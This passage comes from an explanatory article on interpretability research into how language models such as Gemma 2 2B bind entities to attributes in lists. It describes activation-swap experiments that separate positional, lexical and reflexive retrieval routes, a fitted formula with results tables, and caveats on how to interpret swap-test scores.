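Models need something like the reflexive route, roundabout as it seems, to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" A position can't attend to later ones, so the position of "Tim" can't hold any information about "tea", which comes afterwards. Instead, the position of "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve and follow when "tea" appears in the question.

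To separate the routes, the team used a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the last token's activation from this prompt into the run on the first one, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each route predicts a different result:

| Route | Copied information | Predicted answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
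| Positional | Second clause | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the swap has no effect) | – | tea |

The model would also answer "pie" if the copied activation already contained that answer. To test this, the team ran a version in which the second prompt's answer was "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod", as expected if the activation held only a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt. When the team copied the activation from one layer later, the model did answer "cod". So the model could give an answer from outside the list, but had not yet retrieved one at the earlier layer.

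How much each route contributed depended on where the copied position fell in the list. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 clauses, the positional route almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the predicted one, as if the model represented the position only approximately. The positional route became less reliable in the middle as the list grew longer.

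The order of words within a clause also mattered. Most of the tasks had three items per clause, such as a performer, a style of music and an instrument. Where position wasn't enough to find the answer, the model relied mostly on the lexical route if the answer came last in its clause, mostly on the reflexive route if it came first, and on both if it came in the middle. The team found similar patterns in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

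The balance also shifted when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put irrelevant sentences between the clauses. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical route weakened and the positional signal almost vanished for most of the first half of the list. They suggest this could be why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Predicting the mixture

The team then combined the routes in a formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to clauses P, L and R, the score for the item in clause i is

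score(i) = w × N(i; P, σ) + [u(L) if i = L] + [v(R) if i = R].

Here N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ varies with P. The weight w is a single number, while u and v have a separate value for each clause. With 20 clauses, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. The team fitted them to Gemma 2 2B's average answers after swaps, using most of the 8,000 possible combinations of P, L and R. They then tested the formula on combinations left out of the fit.

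This table shows how closely several versions matched the model's probabilities on the music task, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Version | Answer first in clause | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical route | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive route | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional route | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
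| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the full formula averages 0.95 and the prevailing view 0.44, but this contrast overstates what the two extra routes, lexical and reflexive, contribute. The version that averages 0.44 puts all the probability on exactly one clause, which is why it does worse than assigning every clause the same probability. Allowing position to be approximate raises the average to about 0.76, and the two extra routes account for the rest of the increase.

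Each data point is an average over 150 swaps, so a match of 0.95 also doesn't mean that the formula correctly predicts 95% of individual answers. The swaps are designed to make the routes point to different items. In an ordinary prompt they all point to the same item, so a model can answer correctly even when its information about position is imprecise.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied what happens when the pairings change. They gave models a list of three boxes and their contents, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two. The models apparently left the original pairings in place when they processed the instruction, and computed the effect of the swap only when a question required it. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same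 size.

### What a swap score depends on

An explanation can score well on a swap test by ruling out very little. If the Redwood team had let the induction heads use everything in the text, there would have been nothing to scrub and the score would have been 100%. Their 86% for the fourth version is arguably better than the 91% for the third, because the fourth makes more precise predictions about what the heads ignore.

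A high score also doesn't rule out other explanations. Feng and Steinhardt's tag exchanges worked almost perfectly, but they used lists of two pairs. Every pair in such a list is either first or last, where the positional route is strongest. With only two possible answers, a swap also can't produce a different answer for each of the three routes. Researchers still use such lists. For example, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests for binding tags with two pairs per prompt.

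Researchers can only test explanations they have thought of. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses can miss the structure that is there. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) faced a similar difficulty in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* when they looked for binding features in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method finds features that researchers define in advance, and these may not be the units the model uses.

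The same explanation of the same model can score differently on different inputs. The Redwood team's scores were lower when they counted every token instead of only those that repetition predicts well. For Gemma 2 2B, position explains almost all the answers at either end of a 20-clause list but only about a fifth of them in the middle, so an average over the whole list depends on how many questions cover each part.
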